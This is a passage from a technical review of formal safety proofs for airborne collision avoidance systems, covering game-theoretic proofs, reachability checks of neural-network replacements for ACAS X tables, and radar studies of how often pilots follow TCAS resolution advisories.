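Kouskoulas and colleagues dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They describe each aircraft's vertical motion as a sequence of manoeuvres, each with a duration, a range of target vertical rates and limits on acceleration. The pilot can do anything within those limits. They model delayed compliance as two consecutive manoeuvres, the first allowing several seconds of mostly unrestricted flight and the second targeting the advised range of vertical rates.

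For each aircraft, this gives a highest and a lowest possible altitude at every moment. The encounter is safe if the two ranges stay more than 100 ft apart whenever the aircraft might be within 500 ft horizontally. Those times are calculated separately and are the only horizontal information used, so the method allows the aircraft to turn. In one example, two aircraft on circular paths might be within 500 ft horizontally from 11.2 to 20.7 seconds and from 43.5 to 53.0 seconds.

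The team checked its proofs in Coq, a general-purpose theorem prover. Coq had no ready-made version of the logic that KeYmaera uses, so the team had to build the theory of vertical motion from scratch.

When both aircraft have advisories, both pilots can respond late. If the intruder in the level encounter receives a descend RA and its pilot has the same limits as the ownship's, the proof requires 42.7 seconds of warning with δ = 5 seconds and a free acceleration of g/2, compared with 44.7 seconds when the intruder was certain to stay level. The second advisory saves only two seconds because, although each aircraft now needs to cover only half of the 100 ft, each may first climb or dive towards the other.

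The same kind of allowance made Lygeros and Lynch's TCAS theorem so cautious.

Kouskoulas and colleagues applied their test to encounters where both aircraft carried a prototype of ACAS X. They assumed straight horizontal flight and pilots who respond five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after each later one. Of the 589,560 states tested, 29,295 (about 5%) were safeable counterexamples. When the team ran full ACAS X simulations from these, 3,301 ended in an NMAC, about one in nine of the counterexamples and 0.6% of all the states tested. The team chose the states from the table without regard to how often aircraft reach them, so these figures do not estimate risk in service.

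In all 3,301 cases, the aircraft were closing horizontally at only 10 to 200 ft/s, as they do on nearly parallel paths. At 100 ft/s, they can take 10 seconds to pass through NMAC range, and the advisories have to keep them apart vertically throughout. The researchers concluded that ACAS X was based on a wrong assumption about how long aircraft stay close horizontally. Its developers were working on a correction for the final version.

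Kouskoulas and colleagues originally planned to prove the whole table safe, first at its stored points and then between them. The first full run, on an earlier version, took nearly a month to set up and complete, and found more unsafe advice than the team could easily classify. Some of the counterexamples were going to stay in the system. The team therefore stopped trying to guarantee the safety of ACAS X as a whole, and instead set out to prove which parts of the table are safe and describe the dangers in the rest.

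## Proofs for manoeuvring intruders and neural-network advisories (2019 to 2022)

Kouskoulas and colleagues' method allows an intruder to manoeuvre, but Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) object in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that the analyst must know the full sequence of manoeuvres beforehand. They used KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, to look for a guarantee against an intruder whose manoeuvres are not known in advance.

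The proof models the encounter as a hybrid game, a hybrid system in which two players, the ownship and the intruder, make the open choices. It allows the intruder any manoeuvre within its limits because a pilot who doesn't intend to collide can still do the same harm through confusion, as the crews at Yaizu and Überlingen did.

### The order of moves

When the intruder can manoeuvre vertically, the game repeats four steps:

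1. The computer picks any advisory whose safe region contains the current state.
2. The ownship, knowing the advisory, picks a vertical acceleration of at most a_max up or down.
3. The intruder picks a vertical acceleration smaller than *c*, up or down.
4. Both aircraft fly on for any length of time.

The intruder can repeat steps 3 and 4 any number of times before the ownship moves again. Cleaveland and colleagues give it this advantage because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The ownship must therefore choose an acceleration that works whatever the intruder does next.

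The ownship also gets an advantage, because its acceleration limit a_max must be at least a_lo + *c*, where a_lo is the smallest acceleration that counts as compliance. Without a condition like this, safety could not be proved, since a strictly more manoeuvrable intruder can always catch the ownship.

### From every response to some response

The theorem is that the ownship has a winning strategy. This differs from the earlier theorems in what it promises a pilot:

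The earlier proofs show that *every* compliant response to a safe advisory avoids an NMAC. The game proofs show that for every safe advisory there is *some* response that prevents an NMAC, whatever the intruder does within its limits.

Under the earlier theorem, any response that meets the compliance condition is safe, even a clumsy one, so the pilot doesn't need to know anything about the proof. The game theorem guarantees only that a safe response is still available, and a pilot who complies in the ordinary sense may not be flying it.

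Fortunately, each proof contains an explicit strategy, so it is possible to check what the pilot would have to do.

Against an intruder that flies straight, the pilot's strategy is the minimum compliant response from the earlier proofs: accelerate at a_lo, then hold the advised rate. The same strategy works against an intruder that changes its horizontal speed or direction, because the safe region is defined more conservatively. In that game the intruder can repeatedly change the closing speed to any value from zero to a fixed maximum, but it can't turn round and chase the ownship. An advisory passes the test only if it is safe at every closing speed in that range. In both games, the pilot can win knowing only the advisory.

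A vertically manoeuvring intruder is harder to handle because the pilot has to accelerate at a_lo + *c* until the ownship is climbing faster than the intruder by the required amount, and then keep accelerating at *c* in case the intruder also accelerates at *c*.

In the level encounter, suppose a climb RA at 1,500 ft/min appears 15 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally, and the intruder immediately starts accelerating upwards at 0.1 g. The intruder rises about 360 ft in that time. A pilot who responds at once with 0.25 g and settles at 1,500 ft/min gains 336 ft, which leaves about 26 ft between the aircraft and results in an NMAC. A pilot following the winning strategy pulls 0.35 g, then continues to accelerate at 0.1 g, and passes 336 ft above the intruder. By then the ownship is climbing at about 4,400 ft/min, nearly three times the advised rate. Even if the intruder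 stays level, the same strategy takes the climb rate to about 4,000 ft/min.

The advisory "Climb, climb" does not tell the pilot to do this. The strategy requires the intruder's acceleration limit and the difference between the two aircraft's vertical rates. Cleaveland and colleagues consider it reasonable for the ownship to monitor that difference, since ACAS X tracks the intruder. But they model the ownship as a single player, combining the computer that has the measurement with the pilot who has to fly the manoeuvre. The pilot receives a target for the aircraft's own vertical rate, which the model derives from the intruder's vertical rate at the moment of the advisory. If the intruder then changes its rate, the target is out of date.

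The computer could issue a higher target each time the intruder speeds up. A crew would experience this as a series of strengthened advisories, each with its own response delay.

### Three classes of model

The seven models differ in how long an advisory has to stay safe and in how the intruder can move.

| Class | Condition on the advisory | Intruders covered |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite-time | Safe even if it stays in force forever | Steady; vertical manoeuvres; horizontal manoeuvres |
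| Bounded-time | Safe up to a set time, when the computer must choose again | Steady; vertical manoeuvres |
| Safeable | Safe up to a set time, when some further advisory is safe forever | Steady; vertical manoeuvres |

The bounded-time models are an intermediate step. If no safe advisory exists when the time runs out, the model cannot continue, and the theorem is then trivially true because nothing further can happen in it. The safeable models prevent this by requiring that a safe follow-up advisory exist before the computer may issue the first one.

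As in the earlier safeable proofs, these two classes also need an upper limit, a_up, on how hard the pilot responds, because the follow-up may be a reversal. The safeable model with a manoeuvring intruder requires a_up to exceed a_lo + 2*c*. With the usual values of half a g for a_up and a quarter of a g for a_lo, *c* must be less than g/8. The gentle accelerations at Überlingen fit within that limit, but an intruder following its own RA with the standard quarter of a g exceeds it, even though its manoeuvre would normally help.

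None of the seven models contains a response delay. Cleaveland and colleagues list the standard delays of 5 and 3 seconds in their table of advisories, but in every model the ownship sets its acceleration as soon as the advisory appears. The only clock in the models counts the time until the next advisory.

The bounded-time and safeable proofs assume even faster reactions. In their strategy, the ownship stops accelerating once it reaches the required difference in vertical rates. If the intruder's manoeuvres push that difference out of the permitted range, the model alerts the ownship at that moment, and the ownship immediately picks a new acceleration. An autopilot might come close to this, but a crew that needs 2.5 seconds to react to a reversal would not.

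### What a delay would cost in the game

The earlier delayed model gives a way to estimate the effect. Before the pilot responds, an intruder accelerating towards the ownship at *c* reduces the separation exactly as if the ownship were accelerating against the advisory at *c*. The formula for the lowest possible height gain therefore uses a_d + *c* in place of a_d, and the result is now the height above the intruder.

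The next table applies this to the level encounter and shows how much warning a climb RA needs to guarantee 100 ft of separation when the ownship stays level during the delay. This extension is not among the published theorems, and it assumes that the pilot flies the winning strategy perfectly after the delay.

| Response delay δ | Intruder stays level | Intruder accelerates at up to 0.1 g |
|---|---|---|
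| 0 s | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| 3 s | 8.6 s | 10.6 s |
| 5 s | 10.6 s | 14.8 s |
| 10 s | 15.6 s | 28.6 s |

With no delay, the manoeuvring intruder requires no more warning than a steady one, because the ownship can outmanoeuvre it from the start. Cleaveland and colleagues could therefore reuse the safe region for a steady intruder unchanged. With a five-second delay, the manoeuvring intruder requires about 4 seconds more warning, and with a ten-second delay it requires 13 seconds more. The safe regions in the game proofs are therefore too large for a human pilot, and the error grows quickly with the delay.

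Adding a delay to the proofs would also take work. The KeYmaera X proof script for the simplest model has 163 steps, while the scripts for the two safeable models have 3,402 and 2,782.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

The game theorems apply to any advisory that passes the safe-region test, regardless of which computer issued it. Whether a particular computer issues only such advisories is a separate question, which became harder to answer when researchers proposed replacing the ACAS X tables with neural networks.

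According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the tables for ACAS Xu take up more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for older avionics. The proposed replacement is a set of 45 neural networks that take up about 3 megabytes in total. A neural network here is a long formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, which a training program tunes until the formula's output is close to the scores in the table. The computer then issues the advisory with the best score.

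Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, at Stanford University, built VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely based on early versions of ACAS Xa. One version of their neural networks compressed a 1.22-gigabyte table to 103 kilobytes and chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. The disagreements in the other 5.1% might be harmless, but even a network that agrees with its table at every stored point could behave unexpectedly between those points.

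Engineers can't tell from the formula what the network will do, but verification tools such as Reluplex and ReluVal can determine which advisories it can issue within a given box of inputs. A box might include every relative altitude from 200 to 210 ft and every vertical rate from 0 to 2 ft/s. The check covers every point in the box, whereas the comparison of the ACAS X table with its safe regions left the space between stored points partly unchecked.

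A proof that rules out an NMAC has to include the aircraft's motion and the pilot's response as well as the possible advisories, because a sequence of reasonable-looking advisories can still lead to an NMAC. Computer scientists call this closed-loop verification, since each advisory changes the state from which the network computes the next one.

### Moving the cells forward

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) describe their approach in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*. It works as follows:

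1. Divide the encounter states into small boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find every advisory the network can issue there.
3. Mark all the cells from which an encounter can begin.
4. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, calculate the range of states that the aircraft can reach one second later, given every acceleration the pilot model allows.
5. Mark every cell that this range touches, and repeat for the next second.

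If no marked cell ever contains an NMAC, the system is safe under the assumptions of the model.

In the example cell above, the intruder is 200 to 210 ft higher and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. Suppose the network can issue either a climb or a descend RA there, and the pilot accelerates at exactly 12.2 ft/s². After one second, the intruder is 204 to 216 ft above a descending ownship, or 192 to 204 ft above a climbing one. The analysis has to follow both possibilities, even if each point in the cell leads to only one of them.

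The method is cautious because it treats every marked cell as fully reachable, even if the aircraft can reach only one corner, and these overestimates accumulate from second to second. The absence of an NMAC from the marked set therefore proves safety, but an NMAC in the set may be an artefact of the overestimation. Smaller cells reduce the overestimation but take longer to check.

In Julian and Kochenderfer's first study, the intruder stays level and the ownship's pilot responds immediately, at between g/4 and g/3 for ordinary advisories and at g/3 for strengthened ones. When no advisory is in force, the pilot can accelerate freely at up to g/8. The system had 3.65 million cells, and Reluplex needed 175 hours of processor time to find the possible advisories. No NMAC was reachable, but one became reachable when they let the pilot accelerate at up to g/2.

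That last result differs from the earlier safe-region theorem, which still holds if the pilot climbs harder than advised. Under that theorem, the computer may change an advisory only if the new one is also provably safe. A network has no such rule and may change its advisory when the pilot pulls up unexpectedly hard.

### How weakly the pilot can pull

A second paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), measures how much variation in the response the proof can tolerate. Julian and Kochenderfer start with a pilot who accelerates at exactly 12.2 ft/s² for an ordinary climb or descend RA and 13.4 ft/s² for a strengthened one. They then widen the range in both directions. The response is still immediate, and the intruder still stays level. For an ordinary RA, the results include:

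| Tolerance | Range of acceleration | Smallest possible separation when the aircraft meet | NMAC ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 g | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 ft/s² | 0.32 to 0.44 g | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 ft/s² | 0.25 to 0.50 g | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 ft/s² | 0.22 to 0.53 g | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 ft/s² | 0.19 to 0.57 g | 12 ft | No |

The same tolerance applies to the pilot's free acceleration when there is no advisory, so the last rows also allow larger movements before the first RA. Apart from its delay, the standard response of a quarter of a g is just within the range the proof covers. The Boeing crew at Überlingen, who pushed with about 0.1 g, would be well outside that range. Their response might still have been safe, since the method can't prove that an NMAC would happen.

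This study also extends the proof past the moment the aircraft meet, which matters on the nearly parallel paths where Kouskoulas and colleagues found NMACs. With no tolerance, the set of marked cells stops changing 29 seconds after the aircraft first meet and still contains no NMAC, so the guarantee holds from then on.

These proofs assume a narrower range of accelerations than the one used to compute the VerticalCAS table. The MDP behind the table can allow a small probability of an NMAC in return for fewer alerts, whereas a reachability proof fails if an NMAC is possible. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead gives probabilistic guarantees for networks based on VerticalCAS. These guarantees depend on a probabilistic model of the aircraft's motion and are only as reliable as the probabilities in that model.

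### Two ways to add a delay

With a delay, the current advisory no longer determines what the aircraft is doing. The analysis must also remember what the network said earlier.

The exact method stores the advisories that the pilot has yet to act on, in order, as part of the encounter state. Each second, the pilot acts on the oldest and the network adds a new one. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the delay. With five advisories and a pilot who is always exactly five seconds late, each cell has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible histories. HorizontalCAS, the turning counterpart of VerticalCAS, has five advisories and about 74 million cells, which would make more than 230 billion combinations. The resulting proof would apply only to a delay of exactly five seconds, so a four-second delay, or one that changed during the encounter, would need a separate proof.

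Julian and Kochenderfer instead let the modelled pilot follow any advisory issued during the last δ seconds, and choose again every second. A single analysis then covers every delay up to δ, including delays that vary. They still track the recent advisories that lead to each cell, so the method saves work mainly by not repeating the analysis for each delay. But the analysis is pessimistic, because the pilot can return to an old instruction after starting to follow a newer one, and the proof must cover the worst possible choice each time.

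With δ = 3 seconds, many NMACs became reachable in VerticalCAS. Lost time does not explain this. In the level encounter, a three-second delay costs 75 ft, and VerticalCAS begins up to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. The cause was a loop of reversals:

1. The intruder is slightly above the ownship, so the network issues a descend RA.
2. The pilot is still following an earlier instruction and climbs past the intruder's altitude.
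3. With the ownship now above, the network reverses to a climb RA.
4. The pilot begins to follow the old descend RA and passes back through the intruder's altitude.

This can continue until the aircraft meet, even though each advisory is sensible for the position at that moment and the pilot obeys each one, but late. In the probabilistic models used to design ACAS X, a late pilot could also continue an old manoeuvre after a reversal, but the delays were random. Here, the pilot's delays are whichever ones do the most harm, so the proof shows that the loop is possible in the model but not how likely it is.

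Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the problem by changing the advisories while keeping the same pilot model. If the network is about to reverse its advisory a second time, the system keeps the existing one. With this rule, no NMAC was reachable in either study with a three-second delay.

Like the usual limit of one reversal in TCAS II, the rule prevents the system from changing direction again if the situation changes after the first reversal. The proof doesn't expose this weakness because the intruder stays level throughout. The game models let the intruder change its manoeuvre but leave out the delay, so neither set of proofs covers the combination of the two that occurred at Yaizu and Überlingen.

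The repaired system still does not cover the standard pilot, who takes five seconds to respond to a first advisory. In the second study, the proof that includes a delay also uses the narrowest acceleration limits, so it holds only for a pilot who responds within three seconds and then accelerates at 0.38 g. The first study allows the more usual 0.25 g.

The table that the networks imitate may be part of the problem. The MDP used to compute it varies the pilot's acceleration but, unlike the MDP behind ACAS X, does not include a random response delay. In the 2011 simulations, tables optimised for the wrong kind of delay led to noticeably more NMACs. A network trained on a table designed for slow pilots might reverse less readily, but Julian and Kochenderfer did not test one.

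### Turning advisories and the same loop

HorizontalCAS issues advisories to turn left or right, as ACAS Xu does for the remote pilots of uncrewed aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. Finding the possible advisories took 227 hours of processor time.

They proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart if the intruder flies straight and the ownship immediately turns at exactly the modelled rate. However, a slight variation in the turn rates made an NMAC reachable. They recomputed the table with a lower penalty for alerts and retrained the networks, which then tolerated variations of 0.2° per second in either aircraft's turn rate. The retrained system also alerts more often. They could not prove safety at all when the two aircraft had the same speed, because the method overestimated how close the intruder could get.

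Julian and Kochenderfer report no delay result for HorizontalCAS, but an error in the measured position caused the same kind of failure. When the position could be wrong by up to 5% of the distance, the network could issue either a strong left or a strong right turn in many cells. In the model, it could then keep reversing until an NMAC occurred. Pilot delay and sensor error both create a mismatch between the network's advice and what the aircraft is actually doing, and Julian and Kochenderfer suggest limiting or penalising reversals in both cases.

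### NMACs with perfect compliance

VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are simplified systems. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the 45 networks trained on an early version of ACAS Xu itself, over its whole range of speeds. They assumed that the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, turning at 1.5° or 3° per second, that the intruder flies straight, and that the sensors are perfect. They acknowledge that a real system must cope with pilot delay, but argue that it should at least be safe when there is no delay.

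The analysis works backwards from every possible NMAC. It calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the positions from which the network would have ordered the turn that led there. It repeats this step until no earlier position remains or the two aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, where encounters begin. If it reaches that distance, it has found a complete path to an NMAC.

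To make the calculation manageable, they round the network's inputs to a grid, for example to the nearest 500 ft and 100 ft/s. They then replay any path to an NMAC that they find on the original networks, without rounding. If the NMAC no longer occurs, they try again with a finer grid.

The search usually found a real NMAC in less than a minute. The examples have different causes:

- **Too slow to escape.** A fast intruder enters the system's range and the network immediately orders a turn, but the slow ownship can't get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix this.
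- **Back into danger.** The ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. The network orders a turn that brings it back, and causes an NMAC that would not have happened without the system.
- **A jump in the numbers.** The intruder's bearing passes directly behind the ownship, and the angle changes from −180° to 180°. The network switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the NMAC. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely root cause.

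These failures also rule out any guarantee, over the full range of speeds, for every pilot who responds within δ seconds. Whatever the value of δ, such a guarantee must cover a pilot who responds at once, so a single NMAC with immediate compliance disproves it.

Bak and Tran could still prove the version with rounded inputs safe under narrower conditions. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s (roughly 590 to 710 knots, faster than an airliner cruises), the proof took about 32 minutes. At 964 ft/s they found another NMAC in the original networks. They also tested the networks at the two fixed speeds used for HorizontalCAS, and proved the rounded version safe in about a minute. The earlier result for HorizontalCAS is therefore weak evidence of safety at other speeds.

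Bak and Tran suggest that rounding the inputs could help with certification, because the network then behaves like a large lookup table that engineers can check entry by entry. A certified aircraft would have to use the rounded version, since the proof does not cover the original network.

Ordinary simulation could easily have missed these failures. Earlier researchers had evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size, drawing starting conditions uniformly from the whole operating range. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 NMACs on average. When they were also approaching each other vertically, the average was 0.07, so about thirteen batches in fourteen would have contained none. In the 150 million vertical encounters, no ownship in an NMAC flew faster than 343 ft/s, whereas the backward search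 had found a case at 964 ft/s.

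## How often pilots comply, and what that does to the guarantee (2017 to 2026)

Each proof and simulation described so far assumes a particular pilot response. How well the results apply to real traffic depends on how many crews respond that way. Airlines can check this from their flight recorders but rarely share their findings. Most public evidence therefore comes from the RA messages that ground radars receive, as in Lincoln Laboratory's study around Boston.

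### Who responds in the United States

Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 encounters that American radars recorded between 2008 and 2016, mostly around large airports. In each encounter, the first resolution advisory (RA) was to climb or descend, and TCAS never reversed it.

A pilot counted as compliant if the aircraft reached at least 400 ft/min in the advised direction within 15 seconds. This is a lenient test, since the advised rate is 1,500 ft/min. In the level encounter from the earlier sections, a pilot who starts after five seconds and settles at 400 ft/min gains only about 64 ft in 15 seconds, which counts as compliance but ends in an NMAC. An aircraft already climbing at 400 ft/min passes the test for a climb RA even if its pilot does nothing. The radars measured each aircraft only about every 4.6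 seconds, and altitude in steps of 25 or 100 ft, which was too coarse to measure delay or acceleration. Compliant pilots generally far exceeded the minimum, with peak rates averaging about 1,600 ft/min in climbs and 1,300 ft/min in descents.

Even by this test, only 56% responded.

| Encounters | Share of the sample | Pilots who responded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 56% |
| Not on parallel approaches | 68% | 62% |
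| On parallel approaches | 32% | 45% |
| RA opposes the current climb or descent, not on parallel approaches | 20% | 47% |
| RA opposes the current climb or descent, on parallel approaches | 16% | 7% |

Nearly all of the 7% were crews descending towards one of two parallel runways when TCAS issued a climb RA. Following it would have meant abandoning the landing, often when they could clearly see the other aircraft.

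To find out which circumstances matter, Londner and Moss fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join variables that depend on each other statistically. They started with 14 variables, including the type of aircraft, the class of airspace and the angle between the two courses. In the network they selected, arrows run directly to the pilot's response from five variables: whether the RA opposes the current vertical motion, whether the aircraft is on a parallel approach, whether the RA is a climb or a descent, the horizontal distance to the intruder, and the ownship's vertical rate. Once those five are known, the type of aircraft and the airspace don't change the network's prediction.

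The predicted probability of a response ranges from 4% to more than 99%. The highest values are for aircraft that were already descending when they received a descend RA, so these values partly reflect the lenient test.

Londner and Moss then used these probabilities in a simulation of almost four million dangerous encounters. A pilot who responded flew the standard response exactly, and one who didn't respond ignored every RA in the encounter. They compared four assumptions about who responds:

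- every pilot responds
- 86% of pilots respond, whatever the encounter
- 66% respond to climb and descend RAs, and everyone responds to the rest
- each pilot responds to a climb or descend RA with the probability predicted for that encounter, and everyone responds to the rest

The risk ratio rose with each step down this list, whether or not the intruder also had TCAS. The increase between the last two assumptions matters most, because the average response is the same in both. It occurs because pilots are less likely to respond in the encounters where a response would prevent the most NMACs. A simulation that applies the average response to every encounter therefore underestimates the risk.

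The argument's weak point is that Londner and Moss measured how pilots responded in mostly harmless encounters and applied the results to dangerous ones. A crew that ignores a climb RA beside a visible aircraft on a parallel approach might obey the same RA when an unexpected aircraft appears head-on. On the other hand, they assumed that all pilots follow level-off RAs and that every response is on time and strong enough, which makes their estimate of the risk too low.

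They also point out that a computer designed as if pilots were equally likely to follow a climb or a descent may select a descent because it gives slightly more separation, even when pilots in that situation are more likely to follow a climb.

### A year of European recordings

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace. They found 1,256 first RAs in more than nine million flight hours, of which 1,176 lasted at least eight seconds. They could assess compliance for only 1,032 of these, because the radar messages for the other 144 did not include the vertical speed limit that the pilot had to respect.

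They scored each response in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical rate eight seconds after the RA with fixed bands. For a climb RA, Drozdowski (2020), in *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data*, gives these as:

- below zero: opposite
- 0 to 1,200 ft/min: too weak
- 1,200 to 2,200 ft/min: followed
- above 2,200 ft/min: excessive

Method B accounts for what the aircraft was doing when the RA appeared. It allows the pilot five seconds to react and then three seconds of acceleration at 0.25 g, and compares the resulting vertical rate with the measured one, within a tolerance of 300 ft/min. A response counts as opposite only if the vertical rate has changed in the wrong direction.

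| First RA | Number | Followed, Method A | Followed, Method B | Opposite, Method A | Opposite, Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 30% | 18% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 34% | 6% | 4% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 353 | 42% | 65% | 41% | Under 1% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 406 | 44% | 61% | 42% | 0% |
| All | 1,032 | 38% | 55% | 34% | 1% |

Method A's finding that pilots flew a third of RAs in the opposite direction is mostly an artefact. If an aircraft is descending at 1,500 ft/min when it receives a climb RA, and its pilot flies the standard response perfectly, it is still descending at about 50 ft/min eight seconds later, so Method A scores the response as opposite. The same happens with level-off RAs. Aircraft that received one while climbing were climbing at more than 2,100 ft/min on average, and a standard pilot needs over nine seconds to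 stop a climb that fast. Method A counts 348 responses as opposite, 315 of them to level-off RAs, while Method B counts one.

Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses, but say that only data from the aircraft could settle the question. *What's going on up there?*, their earlier magazine article (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), described the opposite responses to level-off RAs as cases where the crew increased the vertical rate. Method B gives almost no support for that description.

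After 12 seconds, the two methods give nearly the same share of RAs followed, at 55% and 54%. The improvement under Method A comes almost entirely from level-off RAs. Under the same method, the share of climb RAs followed is 22% after 8 seconds, 21% after 12 and 14% after 16. The 16-second figure is imprecise because only 42 climb RAs lasted long enough to be measured then, but there is no sign that poor responses to climb RAs improve with more time.

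Responses to later advisories matter more to the guarantees, because safeable advisories, random-delay tables and reversal logic all rely on the pilot's second response. Most of the 169 second RAs in the sample weakened the original instruction. Only 29 required a climb or descent, and pilots followed nine of these by Method A. Six of the 29 were reversals or increases, and pilots flew three of those correctly. The numbers are too small for a reliable rate, but they don't support the assumption that nearly all pilots respond within 2.5 seconds.

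Some crews would not have received an RA at all. Over 14 days, about 1.4% of airline flights reported TCAS as not operating. Another 0.6% flew for at least five minutes above about 10,000 ft in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no RAs. Michalski and Drozdowski attribute this mainly to crews selecting the wrong setting.

In March 2025, the aviation safety reference SKYbrary revised its summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, which still relies on these recordings.

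### Why the compliance rates disagree

The studies used different thresholds, so their headline figures measure different things. For climb and descend RAs alone, they compare as follows:

| Recordings | Test | Pilots who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2005 to 2006 (climb RAs only) | Respond within 5 s and reach 1,500 ft/min | 13% |
| Europe, Method A | Between 1,200 and 2,200 ft/min after 8 s | 24% |
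| Europe, Method B | Rate a standard pilot would have reached after 8 s, within 300 ft/min | 31% |
| United States, Londner and Moss | At least 400 ft/min within 15 s | 56% |
| Europe, Method B, including weak and excessive responses | Any clear change in the advised direction after 8 s | 73% |

The three European rows describe the same 270 RAs. Between a quarter and three quarters of the pilots complied, depending on the test. Under the most lenient test, European crews complied somewhat more often than American crews outside parallel approaches (73% against 62%). The difference may come from where the RAs occurred. About half of the European ones were above 18,000 ft, while nearly all the American ones were lower, around large airports.

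The type of RA also affects the overall compliance rate. Two thirds of the European RAs were level-offs, which pilots follow more often, partly because they usually already intend to level off soon. A study that includes level-offs will report higher compliance than one limited to climbs and descents, even if the pilots are equally good.

Radar timing adds uncertainty. Drozdowski and Michalski note that the ground may receive the message up to three seconds after the RA appears, so the "eight-second" measurement can come as late as 11 seconds into the RA. Some pilots therefore had more than eight seconds to respond. But the tracking software lags behind sudden manoeuvres, which makes prompt responses look slower.

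### Slow responses and absent ones

Method B comes close to testing the condition in the theorems with a five-second delay, because it checks whether the aircraft is moving at least as fast as it would if the pilot waited five seconds and then pulled 0.25 g. Of the crews with a climb or descend RA, 35% passed, counting excessive responses as passes. The theorems with δ = 5 seconds therefore cover roughly a third of these crews. This figure is approximate because the radar data cannot show whether the pilot stayed within the permitted free acceleration before complying.

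It might seem that a longer δ would cover most of the others, but the recordings suggest otherwise. Eight seconds after a climb or descend RA, 63 of the 270 crews had not responded at all. Four seconds later, 22 of those RAs had ended. Among the remaining 41 crews:

- 36 had still not responded
- four had begun to move the wrong way
- one had begun to move, weakly, in the right direction

In the random-delay model used to design ACAS X, a pilot who has not yet responded has a 1/6 chance of starting to respond in each further second, so about half of the 41 should have started in those four seconds. Some of the 22 RAs may have ended because the pilot had begun to respond, but even if all 22 pilots had begun, the total who responded would be 23 out of 63, or 37%, compared with 52% in the model.

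The sample is small and the radar data are coarse, but the pattern fits a population in which some crews are slow and others have decided not to respond. The random-delay model treats both groups as slow, and a proof with a larger δ covers only the slow crews.

Crews in level flight responded worst. Of the 38 who received a climb or descend RA while level, Method B scores two as following it, 11 as responding weakly and 24 as not responding. Compliance was therefore particularly poor in the kind of level encounter that the earlier sections use as an example. The European data also complicate the American finding that pilots resist an RA that opposes their current motion. In Europe, 83% of crews who received a climb RA during a descent moved in the right direction, though most did so weakly.

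### Many unfollowed RAs involved no danger

TCAS has no data on the crew's intentions. If an aircraft is climbing fast towards an assigned altitude 1,000 ft below another aircraft, TCAS projects the climb past that altitude and may issue an RA, even though the crew is about to level off. In one European case of this kind, the crew complied more than 20 seconds after the RA, and the aircraft still passed 952 ft apart vertically. Method A classified the response as opposite.

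American procedures produce another common case. Aircraft under air traffic control often pass 500 ft above or below light aircraft flying by visual rules. This separation is normal and legal, but the TCAS threshold for vertical distance is at least 600 ft, so the computer may issue an RA. In *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, Olszta and Olson (2011) examined 36,689 RAs from five American terminal areas and linked 66% to the 500-ft separation and another 7% to a 1,000-ft separation.

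These percentages explain how crews can ignore a large share of RAs without frequent collisions, and how a crew could conclude from experience that RAs are usually unnecessary. But they cover all RAs, including many that only require the pilot not to change the vertical rate, so they don't show that three quarters of the *unfollowed* climb and descend RAs were harmless.

FlightGlobal reported that the international associations of pilots and controllers called the trend alarming after EUROCONTROL published its first results. The controllers' association also advised its members not to ask pilots to hold a high vertical rate all the way to their assigned altitude unless necessary. This would reduce nuisance RAs even if pilot compliance did not improve.

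It remains unclear whether crews comply more often when the danger is real. In Lee and Wolpert's model, a pilot who expects a very close pass has more reason to follow the RA. The closest European encounters do not show this pattern. Excluding excessive responses and encounters with more than one RA, Michalski and Drozdowski found 38 climb and descend RAs after which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 ft vertically. By Method B, crews followed seven of them, or 18%, compared with 31% in the full sample. But poor compliance may be why some of these encounters were close, since ignoring an RA leaves the aircraft closer together.

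In the five encounters where crews followed a descend RA, the aircraft passed 393 ft apart vertically on average. The average was 250 ft in the nine encounters where crews didn't respond, and the one aircraft that moved the wrong way passed within 69 ft.

### The reasons pilots give

Radar cannot show why a crew did not respond. In 2017, EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots about the previous five years and received 3,800 replies from 90 countries. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* reports the analysts' estimate that crews did not follow about 11% of RAs, after allowing for pilots who reported several. This is far below the radar figures. Self-selection may account for some of the difference, since the survey was voluntary. Memory may also contribute, since a pilot who responded late or weakly may sincerely remember having followed the RA.

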